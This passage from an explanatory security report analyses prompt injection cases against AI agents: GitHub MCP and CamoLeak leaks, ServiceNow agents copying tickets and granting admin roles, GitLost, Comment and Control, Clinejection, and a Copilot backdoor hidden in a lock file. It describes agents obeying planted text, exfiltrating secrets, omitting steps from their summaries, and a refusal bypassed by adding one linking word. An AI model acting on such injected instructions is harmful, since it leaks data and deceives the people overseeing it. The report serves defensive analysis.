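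Much of this work carries no risk of a leak. If the same five people can read two private repositories, an agent that copies text from one to the other reveals nothing. A leak requires at least one person who can read the destination but not the source. The rule, however, blocks every crossing regardless of who can read each repository.

A commenter in the Hacker News discussion suggested a more selective rule. Once a session has read private data, software outside the model would mark it as tainted and stop it from writing to any public place. The agent could search all of a team's private repositories, but the rule would block the pull request in the demonstration. It would also block the copied bug fix unless someone approved it. A rule that only separates public from private would miss leaks through a private repository shared with a contractor, who can read what the agent writes there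 but shouldn't see the salaries.

Neither rule, as described, prevents tampering within a single repository. The one-repository rule also covers only data from repositories. If the same agent can read the user's email or local files, it could put their contents into a pull request for the game without opening a second repository.

### Approval prompts and "always allow"

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so a user who read every request carefully could have stopped the leak. Invariant wrote that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching individual actions, but gave no figures.

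Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. About 62% of them have at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed.

A high approval rate could mean that most requests are safe, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. It gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

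The company published these results to explain why it was replacing the prompts, and the testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Even so, the gap is so large that it is hard to treat a confirmation box as the main protection.

The GitHub prompts would probably have been harder to judge than Anthropic's dangerous commands. The user would first see a request to list issues, which they had just asked for, and then requests to read files in their own repositories. The last prompt would propose a pull request in their own project, and the user would find the salary only by reading the pull request's text. DevClass, writing about "confirmation fatigue", similarly notes that a prompt protects the user only if they check all the details of the action.

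*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, a survey from January 2026, puts part of the blame on GitHub's server because the token grants blanket access and the server doesn't require confirmation before each file it reads. More confirmation prompts would probably just wear users down faster. A more promising idea, from a commenter on Hacker News, is to require confirmation only when the model tries to write to a public repository. Those prompts would be rarer, and they would appear at the step where the data gets out.

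Anthropic now automates a check at that step in Claude Code's auto mode. A second model reviews the agent's actions, and before a pull request goes out, the system checks whether its destination is public, private or trusted. The reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, but the experiment didn't test personal details in a README, so the figure doesn't show how reliably the reviewer would stop a leak like the one Invariant demonstrated.

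### What GitHub changed

GitHub added several protections to the server, although Invariant had argued that server-side patches could not solve the problem. In August 2025, the remote server hosted by GitHub began scanning everything an agent sends through its tools to a public repository. If the scan finds a secret, such as a password or an access key, the server blocks the call, but the user can override this. According to GitHub's current documentation, the protection is on by default.

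This scan would stop an agent from pasting an API key into a public pull request, but it would have let through everything that leaked in Invariant's demonstration, because a project name, a salary and a plan to move abroad don't look like credentials. GitHub warned that the scan "won't stop non-secret data leaks".

In December, GitHub (2025) changed the server to filter incoming text. By default, it now removes invisible characters, hidden HTML and other text that GitHub's website doesn't display. Nakibly and Babo's replay suggests that this kind of filtering is worthwhile. They gave the 43 attacks they had found to five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. None succeeded once they removed HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source that readers don't see. The filter would not have removed the fan's suggestion, which was ordinary visible text.

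GitHub also introduced lockdown mode, which users have to turn on. In this mode, the server checks whether the author of an item in a public repository has push access, the right to change the repository's code directly. If the author lacks it, the server returns an error when the agent tries to read their issue or pull request, and omits their comments and reviews from the results. Of these changes, only lockdown mode directly targets the attack Invariant demonstrated, because it would have kept Claude from reading the stranger's issue.

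It would also have kept Claude from doing much of what the user asked, which was to look at the open issues, because strangers write many of the issues in a public project. DevClass had called an early proposal for such a filter "interesting but crude" because it would remove many useful contributions. GitHub's guide to lockdown mode lists legitimate jobs that need the filter off, including sorting new issues, drafting plans from them and detecting spam. Agents with these jobs read the most text from strangers, and GitHub expects them to have other safety controls.

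The filter can also block too much. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) describes a test on a public repository where the tester was not a collaborator. The server refused to return a stranger's issue, as intended, but it also refused one by an author who should have had push access. The error messages indicated that the tester's token didn't have permission to look up the authors' rights. When the server can't check an author's rights, it seems to withhold the text. This is safer than returning the text unchecked, but it makes lockdown mode poorly suited to reading other people's projects.

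Coworkers can get around lockdown mode without exploiting a bug. It treats a contractor with push access to the public game as trusted there, even if they aren't allowed to see Jupiter Star. The filter also doesn't apply to private repositories. If 20 employees can write issues in one private repository and only three can open another, any of the 20 could plant a request aimed at the second, and lockdown mode would let it through.

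The mode has also had bugs. NIST's *CVE-2026-48529 Detail* (2026), published on 26 June, describes a flaw that affected versions from 0.22.0 until GitHub fixed it in 1.1.2. When one running copy of the server handled requests from several people, it kept the credentials of the first person to connect and used them to check authors' rights for everyone who connected later.

According to Docker's *CVE-2026-48529*, which reproduces GitHub's advisory, the server might get the authors' rights wrong and pass a stranger's text to a later person's model if the first person couldn't see a repository that the later one could. If the first person's token expired, the checks failed for everybody until someone restarted the server. The advisory rates the flaw medium, at 6 out of 10. The security company Aikido lists a separate fault in the mode's permission checks, fixed in version 1.0.3, that could also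 have let malicious users past the filter.

### CamoLeak: stealing text one image at a time

Choosing a narrower token doesn't help with an assistant that automatically has all of its user's permissions, such as Copilot Chat, which is built into GitHub. In June 2025, a researcher at the security company Legit Security found that a contributor could use Copilot Chat to read other people's private code. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* gives the flaw a severity of 9.6 out of 10. The OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) lists press coverage from 8 October 2025.

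The attacker opens a pull request whose description contains instructions for Copilot in a comment that GitHub doesn't display. The repository's owner gets the usual notification, but it doesn't show the hidden text. When someone asks Copilot to explain the pull request, Copilot reads the hidden text and can follow its instructions to access any private repository that this person can open.

The researcher first had Copilot put the private text into a link for the user to click, as in the Slack AI attack. An image would leak the text without a click, but GitHub's pages load images only from addresses that GitHub controls. GitHub fetches images from other sites through a proxy called Camo. Camo accepts only addresses that GitHub has cryptographically signed, so Copilot could not leak the text by putting it in a new image address.

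The researcher got around this by first having GitHub sign a separate image address for each letter and symbol. The hidden comment contained these addresses and asked Copilot to display the private text as a row of images. As the victim's browser loaded the images in order, Camo requested each one from the researcher's server, and the sequence of requests spelled out the text. Every image was a single transparent pixel, so the victim saw nothing unusual.

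The most valuable items are often short enough to leak at one image per character, though copying a whole codebase this way would be slow. The researcher obtained the description of an undisclosed security flaw from an issue in a private project. The researcher also got Copilot to search the victim's code for an AWS key and leak the result.

In this attack, Copilot's ability to display images extended W_G to the attacker's server, as link previews did for agents in Slack. Copilot didn't write to any repository. The theft was much harder to notice than in Invariant's attack, which left a pull request visible to the owner.

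GitHub reported that it had fixed the flaw by 14 August 2025 and had done so by disabling all images in Copilot Chat. This was practical because few people need images in a coding assistant's answers. The equivalent change to the MCP server would be to stop agents from writing to public repositories, but many users installed the server for that purpose. Disabling images also didn't prevent another attack that Legit Security's researcher had demonstrated, in which a hidden comment made Copilot recommend a malicious software package to another user. That attack doesn't require Copilot to send anything back to the attacker.

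## ServiceNow, 2025: a help-desk ticket borrows an administrator's rights

In the GitHub attacks, private text ended up on a public page or an outside server, but on a company's help desk an attacker can receive it in their own ticket. Many large companies run their help desks on ServiceNow, where employees open tickets to report a fault or ask for a laptop, and support staff handle them. The staff can use Now Assist, ServiceNow's set of AI features, whose agents read, sort and update tickets.

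In November 2025, Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells security software for cloud services, described a test in which a user with very few rights obtained the contents of a ticket they weren't allowed to open. The attacker only filed a ticket of their own, without stealing a password, getting anyone to click a link or speaking to an agent.

### From one ticket to another

Costello set up two of ServiceNow's built-in agents in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. The categorising agent could read and summarise a ticket. The record agent could read, create and update many kinds of record, including tickets.

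Costello then created a user who could open tickets but couldn't read anyone else's, and filed a ticket from that account. The ticket's description instructed any agent reading it to first copy the text of another ticket, identified by number, into this one. The instructions allowed an agent that couldn't do this itself to find other agents that could.

The administrator asked the categorising agent to deal with the new ticket. The agent read the description and treated the copying as part of its task, but it had no tool for editing records. In this situation, Now Assist's Orchestrator searches for another agent that can do the work. It brought in the record agent, which opened the forbidden ticket and pasted its description into the attacker's. The attacker could then read the stolen text in their own ticket.

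The planted text presented the copying as a condition for categorising the ticket, then allowed the original task to continue. An administrator who got the requested category would have had little reason to look further.

The attacker had to name a ticket. The two tickets in the test had consecutive numbers, so an attacker could probably count back from their own, though without knowing what they would find. Otherwise, they had less to guess than the attacker in the Slack case, who had to anticipate a colleague's question. Support staff have to deal with every ticket, so if they use an agent to categorise them, it will read the planted one.

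AppOmni calls the attack second-order prompt injection. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* also uses that term, but the attack is indirect prompt injection. AppOmni gave no success rate, so the test doesn't show how often the agents would have followed the injected instructions.

### Whose rights the agents used

The access control list on the forbidden ticket blocked the attacker from opening the ticket directly. It let the record agent in because Now Assist agents ran by default with the privileges of the user who started the interaction. The check did not cover who had written the text that the agents were following.

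ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents* presents this rule as an aid to accountability, because investigators can use the logs to see which agent acted and who approved its action. In Costello's test, such logs would have recorded an agent working for the administrator, and an investigator would have had to read the attacker's ticket to learn what prompted the agent to act.

In the earlier notation, R_B and W_B contained the attacker's own tickets, while R_G and W_G contained everything the administrator could read and change through the two agents' tools. The forbidden ticket was in R_G but not in R_B. The attacker's ticket was in both W_G and R_B, and it was used to deliver the instruction to the agents and return the stolen text to the attacker.

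Nothing left the platform, so a filter on outgoing links, images or email would not have caught the attack. Invariant's one-repository rule for GitHub would also be hard to apply here, because both tickets were the same kind of record in the same system. Help-desk agents also have good reasons to open several tickets in one session, for example to find duplicates.

Running an agent with the invoking user's rights is a sensible defence against a different attack, in which a user asks the agent directly for something they aren't allowed to see. If the low-privileged user had asked for the forbidden ticket this way, the request would have failed because the agent would have had only that user's rights. ServiceNow also offers an "AI user", an identity with fixed roles of its own. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* explains that an agent set up this way can complete a task even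 for someone who lacks the necessary rights. Narrow roles would limit what a planted ticket could achieve, but broad ones might let an employee get another person's ticket just by asking, as with the company-wide credentials that Goel describes.

If the agent had been limited to the rights of the ticket's author, it couldn't have copied the forbidden ticket, because the author couldn't read it. But this limit would also have blocked much of the help desk's work, since an employee who reports a fault usually can't set its priority or assign a technician. A ticket may also collect comments from several people, so the software would have to track who wrote each passage that the model read.

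A less drastic rule would treat reading and writing separately. After reading the attacker's ticket, the agent could still use the administrator's right to set that ticket's category, but it could open other records only if the attacker was also allowed to read them. This would block the copying, but it would also block a legitimate search for similar tickets from other employees.

### Three defaults that let the agents find each other

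The categorising agent couldn't have edited a ticket alone. Now Assist let it recruit a more powerful agent through a feature called agent discovery, which depended on three settings. All of them were on by default when Costello ran the test:

- The language model had to support agent discovery. Customers could choose between ServiceNow's own model, which was the default, and one from Azure OpenAI, and both supported it.
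- The agents had to belong to the same team. Now Assist automatically grouped agents into one team when an administrator deployed them to the same assistant.
- Each agent had to be discoverable, and Now Assist marked agents as discoverable when an administrator published them.

According to AppOmni, most users and even administrators don't know about the components that pass work between agents. An administrator who reviewed the categorising agent by itself would have found only that it could read and summarise tickets, and might reasonably have judged it safe to use on text from anybody. But through those components, the agent could also reach the tools of every other agent on its team.

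A single agent with tools for reading and editing tickets could carry out this kind of attack without discovery. The three defaults were not enough on their own. AppOmni says such attacks succeed only when the tools run without human approval, which administrators can set for each tool. In a separate attack that AppOmni published in January 2026, the record agent's tool for creating records required confirmation. It is therefore hard to tell how many customers had every setting that the ticket attack needed.

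### An administrator role, and email to the outside

Costello also used more complex planted text to make an agent give a malicious user the admin role. This is far worse than copying one ticket, because the attacker needs the agent only once and can then log in and read or change records directly until somebody notices the new role and removes it.

On a system with outgoing mail enabled, Costello got the agents to email the contents of records to an outside address. An attacker who can submit a ticket but can't read it later could use this to get the data. AppOmni notes that the damage depends on the tools of all the agents in the team, so adding one agent that can send mail gives this ability to the others. An attacker can also misuse such tools without planting text. In 2025, ServiceNow's own testers talked an HR agent into changing salaries, according to *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access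 After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026).

ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout Costello's tests. Tickets, like GitHub issues, normally contain requests, so a request to consult another ticket first is not obviously strange. It is improper only because the person asking lacks access to that other ticket.

*Attack What Matters*, a paper from ServiceNow's AI research group, presents an automated tool for finding prompt injections and tests it on the version of Now Assist that security teams use. Some of the injections the tool found changed the assistant's recommendations about reported phishing. A wrong recommendation may be enough to get a phishing email dismissed.

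### "Expected behavior"

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, much as Slack had called its search of public channels "intended behavior". ServiceNow also updated its documentation to explain the settings more clearly. Costello didn't really dispute that the behaviour was intended, and in a comment carried by The Hacker News, a security news site, called the discovery alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior" under certain default options.

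They disagreed about the defaults. ServiceNow could fairly reply that customers want agents to help each other, and that an administrator could change any of the settings. But customers can only change settings they know about, and ServiceNow had grouped the agents and made them discoverable without asking. A documentation update also reaches fewer people than a patch, because a company that never read the new page would have kept its old settings.

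A company was exposed only if its agents read text from people with fewer rights, could reach sensitive records and used their tools without approval. AppOmni didn't say how many customers met all three conditions, so the test doesn't establish Costello's warning that organisations not examining their settings closely were "likely already at risk".

On 19 November 2025, AppOmni (2025) announced AgentGuard, a product that monitors ServiceNow's agents and blocks prompt injection. Costello, who built AgentGuard, recommends it in the write-up of the test. AppOmni's commercial interest is a reason to discount the general warning, but it doesn't undermine the test, since ServiceNow confirmed how its agents behaved.

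### Supervision, separate teams and monitoring

AppOmni's main advice is to use supervised mode, where a person reviews each action before it happens, for any tool that reads, creates, changes or deletes records, or that sends email. The administrator in the test would then have seen a request to read a ticket unrelated to the one they had asked about, a fairly good sign that something was wrong. The sign would be much weaker if the company supervised only changes, because the administrator would see a proposed edit to the ticket they were already working on and would have to notice that the new text came from somewhere else.

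They probably wouldn't notice on a busy help desk, given how few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. Supervision also fails if the attacker can give the approval, as in the attack AppOmni published in January 2026. That attack relied on a flaw, since fixed, that let an outsider impersonate an administrator.

According to AppOmni, a single override property can also switch off supervision by making all of an agent's tools run autonomously if at least one already does. ServiceNow lists the property as off by default, so a company only needs to check that nobody has turned it on.

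Separating agents into teams looks like the stronger remedy for the attack Costello demonstrated, because it doesn't depend on an administrator's attention or the model's judgement. AppOmni recommends that each team contain only the agents needed for one task. In a team without editing tools, the categorising agent could not have copied anything into the planted ticket, even if it had tried to follow the ticket's instructions.

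AppOmni acknowledges that some risk remains, because an attacker can still use whatever tools the team has. For example, a help-desk agent might search other people's old tickets for a solution and post it where the employee who reported the problem can see it. Splitting the search and the posting between two teams would break the service, but if one team does both, an attacker who reports a problem could still receive information from other people's tickets. To prevent this, the company would need to limit the search to tickets or articles that the employee may read.

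AppOmni's recommendations include monitoring, for which it sells a product called AgentGuard. It advises comparing the original task with the tools the agents then used. If an agent was asked to categorise one ticket but opened another and edited a description, that would stand out, at least at a company where agents don't normally do this. AppOmni says AgentGuard can raise alerts and block attacks as they happen, but the write-up of the ticket test doesn't include a measured detection rate.

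ServiceNow now offers monitoring too. Fortune (2026) describes a stage demonstration in which a simulated alert flagged a hidden instruction telling an agent to set shipping charges to $1 and not log the change. One button revoked the agent's permissions and traced what it had done. The timing of an alert matters more for theft than for tampering, because a company can restore a changed shipping charge but can't take back a copied ticket that an attacker has already read.

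### What ServiceNow has changed since

ServiceNow removed the record agent from customers' systems in response to the impersonation flaw, which it fixed in October 2025. Customers can still build an equally powerful agent themselves, as AppOmni points out.

The company has also tightened the rules on who can start an agent. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, says administrators must now define who may find and use each one. New systems deny access to any agent without such a rule, while customers upgrading from an earlier release have to opt in. These rules would not have helped in Costello's test, because only the administrator could use the agents there, and the administrator started them.

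Role masking, which ServiceNow released in December 2025, addresses the attack more directly. An administrator approves a list of roles for an agent, and the agent runs with only the roles on that list that the user who invoked it also has. ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* says this limits the damage from "any prompt-driven error or misuse". If the list leaves out the admin role, an agent started by an administrator can't use that role to promote an attacker.

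Masking would do less to prevent the copying. An agent that categorises and updates everyone's tickets needs a role that covers them all, and that role would normally let it open the forbidden ticket too. An agent's list of roles can also grow, because ServiceNow lets different departments add roles to a shared agent independently. An administrator who holds all those roles would start the agent with the combined access that every department had requested. According to ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent*, masking is mandatory for agents that run as the invoking user, but administrators with elevated access can override the requirement for a particular agent.

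In documentation updated in September 2026, ServiceNow still uses the invoking user's identity by default, the rule at the centre of the case, and advises customers to keep it unless they have a specific need for an AI user. Administrators still decide whether to use supervised mode for each tool, and ServiceNow's *Add tools and information to an AI agent* suggests it for sensitive or critical actions.

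Administrators can make an agent discoverable or not and choose which assistants it serves, according to ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer* from March 2026, which doesn't give the default discoverability setting. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents release notes* list newer default models and add Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude as options, so repeating the test today could produce a different result even with the same settings.

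In October 2026, ServiceNow announced AI Passport, a signed credential that lists the actions an agent may take and the systems it may use, with checks while the agent is working. *ServiceNow adds AI agent controls and employee automation tools* (Gillin, 2026) describes a demonstration with a customer service agent that could approve refunds below $25. The system allowed an $18 refund and blocked a $40 one. Such a limit would help against many kinds of tampering, because it holds whatever a planted message persuades the model to attempt. A limit that stops Costello's attack is harder to write, because a credential that lets an agent read and update tickets would permit the copying unless it also considered who could read the ticket receiving the text.

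## Repository agents that start by themselves, 2026

In the ServiceNow test, an administrator still had to ask the agent to deal with the ticket. Many agents on GitHub need no such request. Once a maintainer sets one up, it runs whenever somebody opens an issue or a pull request, so an attacker can choose when the agent runs as well as what it reads.

These agents work inside automated build pipelines, which do routine jobs on a project's code, such as testing each change and publishing new releases. In GitHub's system, GitHub Actions, a maintainer describes each job in a workflow file, which lists the events that start it, such as a new issue or a certain time of night. Most workflows run fixed commands, but some now pass the event to a language model, which sorts the issue, reviews the proposed change or writes a fix. GitHub's own tool for this, Agentic Workflows, lets maintainers write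 the instructions in plain English. According to *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026), GitHub released it for every repository on github.com on 28 October.

GitHub gives each pipeline job a short-lived token, and maintainers add secrets such as the key for a paid language model or the password for publishing a release. The security researcher Adnan Khan explains in *Copilot or Coconspirator* that GitHub separates two kinds of workflow in public repositories. Privileged workflows run from the project's own branches and can use its secrets, while unprivileged ones run on a stranger's copy of the code with no secrets and a read-only token. But an agent usually needs a model key and permission to post a reply, so maintainers tend to run it in a privileged workflow.

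*GitInject* (2026), a study of such attacks, reports that an agent in the pipeline typically inherits a token for the repository and the ability to post comments that every contributor sees, run commands on the pipeline's machine and sometimes start further workflows. Because no user invokes the agent, R_G and W_G, the sets of items it can read and change, depend on credentials that a maintainer may have set up months earlier, and nobody is there to read an approval prompt.

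### GitLost: a private file in a public comment

In *GitLost*, a 6 July 2026 post for Noma Security, Sasi Levi describes a leak through Agentic Workflows. The workflow started when somebody assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and could post a comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

The attacker's issue looked like a note from a vice president of sales after a customer meeting. According to The Next Web's *GitLost*, the issue's list of points included a question about the contents of a private repository's README. GitHub automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched the README files from a public and a private repository and posted both in a public comment. SiliconANGLE adds that the request also covered a third repository, which had no README.

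As in the ServiceNow test, the attacker planted the request and collected the answer in the same place. The request apparently specified particular repositories, so a real attacker might have had to know or guess the name of a private one.

Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the model at first refused the instruction when Noma's researchers gave it by itself. After trying variations, they found that adding one linking word at the start made the model treat the instruction as a continuation of its task. An attacker can experiment in the same way, though every failed attempt leaves an issue that the maintainers may notice. Levi gives no success rate.

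### Flaw or misconfiguration?

Levi calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product. Expert Insights blames both a workflow with too many permissions and a failed guardrail, while Wing Security argues that the problem is the agent's permissions, not a bug. Noma ran the attack on its own repositories, so the test shows what such a workflow can leak but not how many organisations have one.

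The argument for misconfiguration is that the token GitHub issues to a job covers only the repository the job runs in, so somebody had to give the agent wider access before it could open a private repository elsewhere. MCP Directory's *GitLost* (2026) traces the leak to GitHub's MCP server, which was also the component involved in the 2025 leak. A narrower token would also have kept the private files out of reach in 2025.

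But GitHub had expected agents to misbehave in this way. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), published in March, says its design assumes an agent will try to read things it shouldn't and "abuse legitimate channels to perform unwanted actions." When GitHub (2026) opened the feature to the public in June, the safeguards it listed included read-only permissions, an isolated container, a firewall and a check on the agent's outputs.

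Those safeguards could do little here, which left the model's refusal as the main barrier. The agent needed only read access to the private file, and the workflow explicitly allowed it to comment. The comment went to GitHub, which a firewall for this product has to permit.

The maintainer in such a case has made a mistake, but GitHub's software could catch it by blocking an agent from writing in public once it has read private data. A Hacker News commenter proposed this rule after the MCP leak. Leaving that decision to the model is a weakness in the design, even if the customer chose each permission.

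Noma proposed that GitHub add a warning to its documentation about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web reported in July that GitHub had neither added the warning nor answered questions from the news site The Register. Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* (2026) says that GitHub did update its documentation after the disclosure, but that Noma considers the design flaw still present. The version released in October keeps the agent read-only by default and has separate jobs, with their own permissions, do the writing. However, InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that these protections don't cover jobs that maintainers add themselves or workflows that grant write permission directly.

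A single crafted issue can make an agent publish private code only if the agent has the full lethal trifecta, like the one in GitLost. Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), generalizes too broadly in advising companies to treat any private code an agent can read as "one well-crafted issue away from public."

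### Comment and Control: agents that publish their own keys

The credentials an agent runs on may be worth stealing even if the agent has no access to other repositories. In April 2026, Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, published an attack called Comment and Control. The attack targeted Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

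Anthropic's tool checks proposed changes for security problems. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* reports that Guan put an instruction in the title of a pull request, and the tool posted its own API key as a comment. The text planted for Google's agent began in an issue's title and became more insistent after that. ThreatCluster, which reposted Guan's account, reports that this agent published its full Gemini key on the issue's public page.

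The name is a pun on "command and control", the term for servers through which attackers direct malicious software. Guan needed no such server, because the attacker could both send the instruction and read the key through GitHub.

GitHub's Copilot Agent was better protected. GitHub had added three layers around the model: a filter on the environment in which the agent's commands run, a scan for secrets, and a network firewall. Guan got past all three. The firewall has to let the agent send its work to GitHub, where an attacker can read it if the repository is public. The scan can miss a key written in an unusual form.

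Anthropic paid a bounty of $100, Google $1,337 and GitHub $500. These amounts don't reflect the possible damage, because an attacker could run up a much larger bill with a stolen model key alone, and some pipelines hold more valuable secrets.

Not every repository with one of these agents was exposed. OODA Loop notes that GitHub by default withholds secrets from pull requests from a stranger's fork, so the attack through a pull request's title depended on how the maintainer set up the workflow. Copilot Agent starts work on an issue only after someone assigns the issue to it.

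### Clinejection: from an issue title to a malicious release

Cline is a coding assistant with more than five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an agent to sort new issues. In February 2026, an unknown attacker published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, probably after using that agent to steal the credentials needed to publish it.

Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, had found the weakness in late December. The workflow ran Claude on every new issue, and its settings let anyone with a GitHub account start it. It also copied the issue's title into Claude's instructions. An attacker could therefore use the title to tell Claude that it had to install a helper program before sorting the issue, and installing that program would run the attacker's code. Claude could run any command on the pipeline's machine, so nothing outside the model stopped this.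 Khan tried the attack on a copy of the repository, and Claude Opus 4.5 ran the code in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many attempts there were.

Cline's maintainers had restricted the workflow's GitHub token, and the only secret an attacker could reach directly was the key for Claude. A reviewer who looked only at this workflow might have accepted the risk.

The rest of the attack used a shared cache. GitHub keeps files there that workflows use often, such as outside software packages, so that each run doesn't have to download them again. Any workflow on a project's main branch can add files to this cache. The attacker's code could fill it with junk until GitHub removed the genuine files, then put altered ones in their place. Overnight, a second workflow would load the altered files while building that day's test release. That workflow had the passwords for publishing Cline,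 and code in the altered files could send them to the attacker.

The passwords for publishing Cline's test releases also worked for its normal releases, because two of the marketplaces that distribute Cline tie a password to the publisher, and on npm, the public registry for JavaScript software, Cline used one package for both kinds of release.

The agent could not publish anything, but it could change files that a more privileged job would later run, so W_G was much larger than the token's permissions suggested. To find this kind of access, a reviewer has to check what the other jobs load, as well as which tools and repositories the agent can use.

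### A warning, the wrong token and a real attack

Khan reported the problem through GitHub and by email on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach Cline. Khan received no substantive reply and published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow that day and replaced its credentials. The next day, an anonymous person told Khan that they had working credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline answered that it had revoked every old token.

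Cline had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool, with an added instruction to install OpenClaw, the agent that users can message on Telegram. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that Cline withdrew the release after about eight hours.

Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs rated the overall impact as low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the release didn't start its background service (The Hacker News, 2026). Whoever held the token could have added something much more harmful.

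The malicious release came eight days after Khan's disclosure, but the theft almost certainly happened earlier, because Cline had removed the vulnerable workflow on 9 February. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) instead dates the exploitation of the flaw to eight days after the disclosure. Khan found suspicious failures in Cline's overnight builds between 31 January and 3 February, of a kind that tampering with the cache can cause. According to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, the attacker could have come across Khan's test while Khan was still waiting for Cline to respond, and copied it.

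SafeDep cautions that nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker stole the token. Khan calls the issue-sorting agent the most obvious route but doesn't claim proof. The malicious release is confirmed, but the agent's role in the theft is a strong inference from the timing and the traces in the builds.

Khan mainly recommended removing the agent's ability to run commands and edit files, which it didn't need for sorting issues. Khan also advised Cline to stop loading cached files in any job that holds publishing passwords, and to publish test releases under a separate identity. Either of these last changes would have protected the normal releases even if an issue's author had taken over the agent.

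### Checking who started the run

Anthropic's Claude Code action, which ran Claude in Cline's workflow, normally responds only to people who can change the repository, but Cline had configured it to respond to anyone.

The check was also flawed because the action trusted every GitHub App. A GitHub App is a program that acts on GitHub under its own name, such as a bot that updates outdated packages, and any user can register one. Maintainers want their agent to work with bots they have chosen, but the action did not verify that they had chosen the app. An attacker could therefore use their own app to pass a check that would have blocked their ordinary account.

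GitHub introduced its Copilot coding agent in May 2025, and Khan soon found a way to change its instructions after a maintainer had approved them. The attacker opens a reasonable feature request, which the maintainer reads and assigns to Copilot. In the seconds before Copilot reads the issue, the attacker edits it to add further instructions, and afterwards restores the original text and deletes the record of the edit. Even a careful maintainer could not catch this during review, because the attacker adds the hostile instructions only after the issue is assigned.

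Khan used the added instructions to make Copilot write a new workflow with access to the repository's secrets. GitHub required approval before any workflow run that Copilot itself triggered, but not when somebody else triggered a workflow that Copilot had written. The attacker could trigger the new workflow by opening a pull request against Copilot's branch, and the workflow would send them the secrets.

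GitHub blocked that last step within days of Khan's report and fixed the timing problem in July 2025. François Proulx of Boost Security independently found the same weakness a few days after Khan.

### A backdoor that a maintainer approves

In *Prompt injection engineering for attackers*, a 2025 demonstration, the security company Trail of Bits built a small web application and opened a GitHub issue asking for Spanish and French translations. The issue also contained instructions that GitHub's website did not display but Copilot received.

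When a maintainer assigned the issue to Copilot, it added the translations. It also followed the hidden text by replacing one of the application's outside packages with an altered copy containing a backdoor. The only trace in the pull request was a changed address in a lock file, a long, automatically generated list of the exact packages a project uses, which programmers rarely review line by line. The hidden text also included an instruction to leave this step out of Copilot's descriptions, so a maintainer who relied on its summary would have seen only a translation feature.

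After the maintainer merged the change and deployed the new version, Trail of Bits could send commands to the server running it. The issue's author could then collect data directly from the running application, without the agent having to disclose any.

Copilot worked behind a firewall here too, but the firewall allowed access to the site where GitHub serves users' files, and anyone can put a file there. Trail of Bits reports a successful run but no success rate. A reviewer who checked every address in the lock file would have found the change, so the attack also depended on the common habit of not checking them all.

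### Who starts the run and who writes the text

The maintainer who assigned the translation request was allowed to start Copilot, so a trigger check, which tests whether the person starting a run may do so, would have let it through. To keep the hidden instructions away from the agent, GitHub would have needed an author check, which tests whether the agent should read text from a given person.

The two checks are easy to confuse because they sometimes examine the same person. Whether they do depends on the event that starts the run:

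| What starts the run | Person a trigger check examines | People whose text the agent may read |
|---|---|---|
| A new issue | the issue's author | the issue's author |
| Assigning an issue | whoever assigned it | the issue's author and anyone who commented |
| A maintainer's request to review a change | the maintainer | the change's author and anyone who commented |
| A nightly schedule | nobody | everyone with an open issue |

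Either check would have stopped a stranger's issue in Cline's workflow. In GitLost, GitHub automation had assigned the issue, so a check on the assignment could pass even though a stranger had written the text.

Most of GitHub's recent controls govern how workflows start. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* says that Agentic Workflows run by default only for users with at least write permission, and warns that the issues and comments the agent then retrieves can still manipulate it. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) announced rules for all workflows that let administrators decide which people, apps and events may start them. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) reports that since late July, GitHub has also held workflow runs in public repositories that it considers potentially malicious. A collaborator with write access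 must approve these runs, but approval does not mean they have checked every comment the agent will read.

GitHub's author check for Agentic Workflows is called integrity filtering. GitHub describes a gateway between the agent and its GitHub tools that checks each item's author and whether the project has merged the item into its main branch. The gateway removes items below the required trust level before they reach the model, and records each removal. According to GitHub's *Maintaining Repos with Agentic Workflows*, every public repository now applies such a filter automatically.

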